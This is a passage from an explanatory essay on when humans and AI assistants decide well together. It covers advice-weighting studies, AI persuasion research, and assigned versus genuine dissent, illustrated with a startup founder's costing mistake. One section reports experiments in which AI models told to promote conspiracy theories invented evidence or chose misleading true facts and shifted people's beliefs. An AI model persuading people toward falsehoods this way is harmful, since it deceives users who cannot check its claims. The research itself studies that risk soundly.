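Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, most of which left the final decision to a person. People working with an AI system did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two partners alone by 0.23. The pair beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

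Two tasks from one of the experiments show the contrast. The AI was right 73 percent of the time on both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

If we treat each task as a choice between two answers, the formula still sets limits on *q*, even though the disagreement rates aren't known. On birds, the pair beat the average of the two partners by 13 points. People were wrong on 19 percent of images and the AI on 27 percent, so they disagreed on at most 46 percent, and *q* must have been above 78 percent. On hotel reviews, the pair beat the average by only 5 points. The partners' accuracies differ by 18 points, so they disagreed on at least 18 percent of reviews, and *q* must have been below 78 percent. People were better at choosing between answers on the task they were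 already better at, as Vaccaro and colleagues suspected.

A difficulty with complementing users is that they most need a different view on the subjects they know least about, where they are also least able to judge it. The founder can tell whether an advertising slogan is any good, but may have no idea whether $7 per subscriber is a plausible computing bill.

Pairs also fall short of a strong AI because users sometimes reject its correct answers. If an assistant gets 95 of 100 questions right and the user gets 70, they might disagree on 27, with the assistant right on 26 of those. A user who picks the right side 80 percent of the time, which was excellent in the earlier example, would bring the pair's score to 90.6. That is far better than the user's 70 but worse than the 95 they would get by accepting every answer the assistant gives. As assistants improve, users will need ever better judgment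 to add anything on questions of this kind.

The newest figures come from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and code experiments with generative AI and had reached 1,955 results from 420 papers by late October. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 of a standard deviation, and worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the results included the AI's score by itself, so the second figure is much less certain than the first. The second comparison is also a harsh test, because researchers identify the better partner after seeing the scores, and some of that partner's lead will be luck.

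Pairs did better in experiments where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. That would suit the founder, who could hand over the costing and keep the decisions about design. Pairs also outperformed people working alone by a wider margin when the AI explained its answers, although explanations had made no clear difference in the 2024 analysis. Both findings come from comparing different experiments, so other differences between the experiments may explain them.

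### How far people move

A user who recognises good advice can still give it too little weight. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, showed them another student's estimate for each, and let them revise their own. The weight of the advice is how far a person moves towards it, as a share of the distance:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

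A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it. The advisers were about as accurate as the students, so a weight near 0.5 would have been sensible, but the students' average was 0.27. In the paper's sample question, someone guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and an adviser says 1830. With a weight of 0.27, the final answer would be 1885. The canal opened in 1869, so the error would shrink from 36 years to 16, while a weight of 0.5 would have brought the answer within two years.

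Even though the students gave the advice too little weight, it cut their average error by a fifth, from 56 years to 45. Yaniv calculated that weighting the advice better would have reduced the remaining error by only another 3 to 6 percent. Underweighting therefore adds fairly little error when the adviser is a peer and the errors are random, but it adds a lot when one party has left something out. With a weight of 0.27 on the assistant's figure, the founder would still expect to make about $7 on each subscriber.

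It is less clear whether people discount advice more when it is further from their own view. In a second experiment, the more knowledgeable students gave a weight of 0.33 to advice close to their own estimate and 0.17 to advice far from it, but the less knowledgeable students showed no such decline. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites one later study that found the opposite and another that found no effect of distance. Users may therefore not always dismiss an assistant that differs from them a lot.

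Yaniv's third experiment is the closest test of whether people can tell good advice from bad. A computer made up the advice by adding a fixed number of years to each student's estimate or subtracting it, so half the advice pointed towards the truth and half away from it. Overall accuracy barely changed, as expected from advice that contains no information, but the students gave somewhat more weight to the helpful half. The more knowledgeable students gave advice far from their own estimate a weight of 0.27 when it pointed towards the truth and 0.18 when it pointed away. They could partly tell the difference, presumably because good advice reminded them of things they already knew, whereas the founder has no such knowledge of running costs to recall.

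People's beliefs about an adviser also affect how far they follow the advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets from more than 17,000 people. On average, people moved 32 percent of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, and 48 percent when the description suggested it would be good. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* (Wang and Du, 2018) found that people discount advice less when they trust the adviser or when, unlike the founder, they are unsure of their own answer.

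Telling users how accurate they and their assistant are is only a partial remedy for relying too little on good advice. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, had 89 people judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, with help from seven artificial advisers of differing quality. The researchers compared each final answer with the best one that the available information allowed. People relied more on better advisers but still gave their own judgment too much weight, even after reading a description of both parties' accuracy. Their answers fell furthest short of the best possible ones when the adviser was good.

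### Noticing the objection

In all these experiments, the advice appeared on the screen next to the person's own answer, so nobody could miss it, but a sentence about running costs is easy to skim past in a long reply about an advertising schedule. Results from Velez and colleagues suggest that this difference matters. When their chatbot raised basic income in passing, it typically used 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even among participants who received a passing argument, the estimated effect was only 0.07 of a standard deviation, about a fifth of the open conversation's. Repetition didn't make up for the brevity, since people whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many openings were no more persuaded than those who gave it few.

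Basic income is partly a question of values, whereas a missing cost is a fact, and one sentence pointing it out can change a decision. But the founder has to recognize that sentence as an objection to the plan. "You will lose a dollar a month on every subscriber" is clearer than "Remember to budget for computing," which sounds like a routine reminder.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

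A conversation about a mistake can correct even a firmly held belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory. Participants explained their belief and the evidence that had convinced them, and GPT-4 Turbo answered that evidence point by point. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the AI's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. In *Just the facts*, a follow-up with 1,297 people, the effect persisted under most changes to how the AI conducted the conversation.

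The AI dealt with each person's own reasons, and an assistant could do the same by asking why the founder expects to make $10 on each subscriber and responding to those reasons. But the experiment's topic guaranteed that the AI would be right nearly every time its user was wrong. The experiment shows that people will give up a false belief when an AI argues against it, but it doesn't show whether they would give up a true one as easily.

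Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The table gives the average change in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, in three experiments with versions of GPT-4o.

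| Version | Told to argue against the theory | Told to argue for it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | −11.0 | +4.6 |

In the first two rows, the AI moved people about as far away from the truth as towards it. The instruction to be accurate cut the misleading effect by roughly two-thirds and barely reduced the corrective effect. The misleading effect fell partly because the model sometimes began by listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. It could still mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out context.

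A fourth experiment used newer models, since superseded, and allowed them to invent evidence. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other way, and belief fell by 14 points. Participants showed little resistance to false claims, so whether a model moved them toward the truth depended on its developer's choices.

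### Persuasion that doesn't depend on being right

The same seems true in politics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with ordinary people, elite debaters and professional canvassers in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the main experiment, on British policy questions, AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and researched them beforehand.

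The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well across the 13 groups in the first two experiments, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when claims were inaccurate, since the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only .05 with their sense that the partner had lied or made things up. These are correlations, and a persuader who makes many claims may be better in other ways too. But the results suggest that people respond to the amount of evidence they hear and can't check most of it during the conversation.

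A user who switches to the assistant's answer at the same rate whether it is right or wrong ends up somewhere between their original accuracy and the assistant's. A more persuasive assistant moves them closer to its own accuracy. Persuasion mostly helps the user if the assistant is right 95 percent of the time, but an assistant told which side to take is only as accurate as that side.

The founder's preference for short messages may give some accidental protection against a persuasive assistant. Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about 55 words at a time instead of 294 and wait as long as a person would before replying. Its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, to the level of debaters who had practised against it. The experiment can't separate the effect of brevity from that of the delay. If brevity matters, an assistant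 that copies a terse user's style will be less able to talk that user into or out of a mistake.

Five to ten months later, the shift had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people the researchers could reach again. That is reassuring for opinions about policy. For the founder, when the effect happens matters more than how long it lasts, because one persuasive conversation the day before paying for the advertising is enough to save or lose the money.

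### An assistant from the other side

A developer might try to offset a user's political blind spots with an assistant that leans the other way. That assistant would disagree with the user more often and might lose the user's confidence.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, isolated that loss by changing only what people believed about the chatbot. They had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the party they opposed. Without a warning, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger of two warnings, it fell by 0.86, or 28 percent less. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from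 34 to 22 percent.

The true loss may be larger than 28 percent, because people tend to give milder answers the second time they are asked, and this may explain part of the fall in both groups. If it accounts for 0.2 points of the fall in each group, the conversation itself moved people by 1.00 points without the warning and 0.66 with it, a loss of 34 percent.

People who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more. One hoped-for benefit of an opponent is that it makes people think harder, but these participants put most of the extra thought into defending their original belief. Even so, the suspicious participants' beliefs shifted by most of the amount that the others' did, so a user can learn something from an assistant without seeing it as neutral.

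Under the joint-accuracy formula, a user and a like-minded assistant score 77 if they disagree on 15 questions and the user picks the right side 80 percent of the time. If an assistant from the other side disagrees on 43 questions, but the user becomes defensive and picks the right side only 60 percent of the time, the pair scores 76.8. The user's worse judgment cancels the whole benefit of the extra disagreement. DiGiuseppe and Robison didn't measure *q*, and a real slant would change which questions the assistant gets wrong, so these figures only illustrate how little defensiveness it takes to cancel that benefit.

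### Assigned objections

Groups that lack a dissenter often appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the preferred option. An assistant with a standing instruction to challenge its user does much the same job.

Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that compared assigned dissent with genuine dissent. Participants discussed a case in which they favoured low compensation, and read arguments supposedly from other members of their group. In some groups, one member argued for high compensation. Participants learned either that the member believed this or that the experimenter had asked the member to play devil's advocate. The arguments were word for word the same, so any difference in what participants thought afterwards had to come from the dissenter's apparent sincerity.

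*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that, in an earlier comparison, devil's advocates mainly prompted people to think of more support for their first opinion. In their own experiment, the researchers varied whether the group knew what the advocate really believed, and measured the number and quality of the solutions that groups produced. Sincere dissenters did better than the advocates. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Charlan Nemeth's explanation is that real disagreement stimulates people's own thinking, whereas nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending.

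Assigned dissent still has some value. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a messy planning task and one of two methods for forcing disagreement. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to reach a plan than groups using dialectical inquiry, in which people debate two opposed proposals. A plan that leaves out a cost rests on a faulty assumption, so the founder might accept the delay. The study had no group without forced dissent, so it can't show how much either method added.

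The persuasion experiments suggest that a chatbot's assigned objections can have more force than a human devil's advocate's, which makes it more important that the objections be right. In nearly all of the experiments, the researchers assigned the AI's side, and it still changed people's minds. Participants in the open conversation about basic income rated the chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher than a control group did on how much it was trying to persuade them, and their opinions still shifted. These studies measured opinions, not the quality of people's ideas, so they don't contradict Nemeth.

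The definition of "ritual" here can't depend on what an assistant sincerely believes, so an objection counts as ritual if the assistant would have made it whether or not the user was wrong. The table compares three assistants on 100 of a user's claims, 70 of them true.

| Assistant | False claims it objects to | True claims it objects to | Share of its objections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
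| Independent, right 80% of the time | 24 of 30 | 14 of 70 | 63% |
| Automatically objects half the time, otherwise answers like the independent assistant | 27 of 30 | 42 of 70 | 39% |
| Always objects | 30 of 30 | 70 of 70 | 30% |

When an assistant objects out of habit, its objections lose their value, just as a flatterer's agreement does. The assistant's rare agreement is still valuable.

The table also suggests a test. Researchers could give an assistant matched pairs of plans, identical except that one contains a mistake, and count how often it objects to the flawed and sound versions. If an instruction such as "challenge my thinking" raises both rates equally, the added objections are ritual. If it raises the rate mainly for the flawed plans, it has brought out real objections that politeness was suppressing. Changing the wording might help, because "argue against this plan" requires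 an objection even if the plan is sound, while "check whether anything is missing that would change the profit per subscriber" lets the assistant answer that nothing is.

### The price of more objections

The assistant that objects automatically half the time catches three more false claims than the independent assistant, but it also challenges 28 more true ones. That is worthwhile if missing a mistake is more than about nine times as bad as a false alarm. For the founder it easily is, since checking an invoice takes minutes and the advertising costs $150,000, but for someone choosing a font it isn't. This also depends on the user continuing to check the objections. After the twentieth pointless one, many people would stop reading them and would then miss mistakes they used to catch.

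An assistant becomes more tiring the more it differs from its user, even if it never objects for the sake of it. In the first example, the assistant that disagreed 15 times was wrong in 5 of them, and the one that disagreed 43 times was wrong in 19. With *q* at 0.8, each extra disagreement adds 0.3 of a right answer, so the user has to settle more than three arguments to gain one right answer. The user will also accept some of the false corrections, and a person who abandons a sound idea for a wrong one may never find out.

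Challenging people can also make some of them less willing to use an assistant. Velez and colleagues found that people whose chatbot had quietly argued against their views rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, each by a little over a tenth of a standard deviation. But they trusted it as much as other participants trusted theirs and sent about as many messages, though they were being paid to use it. In the experiment on economic beliefs, the stronger warning reduced people's willingness to use AI to challenge their opinions again by 0.2 standard deviations. These effects are modest, and people's suspicion of an agenda seems to explain much of them.

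An assistant can reduce most of these drawbacks by making its objection easy to check. For example, it can tell the founder that computing costs $7, the app store takes $3 and support costs $1, against a price of $10. The founder can then look up those three figures instead of having to decide whom to trust, as they would if the assistant said only that the plan was too optimistic.
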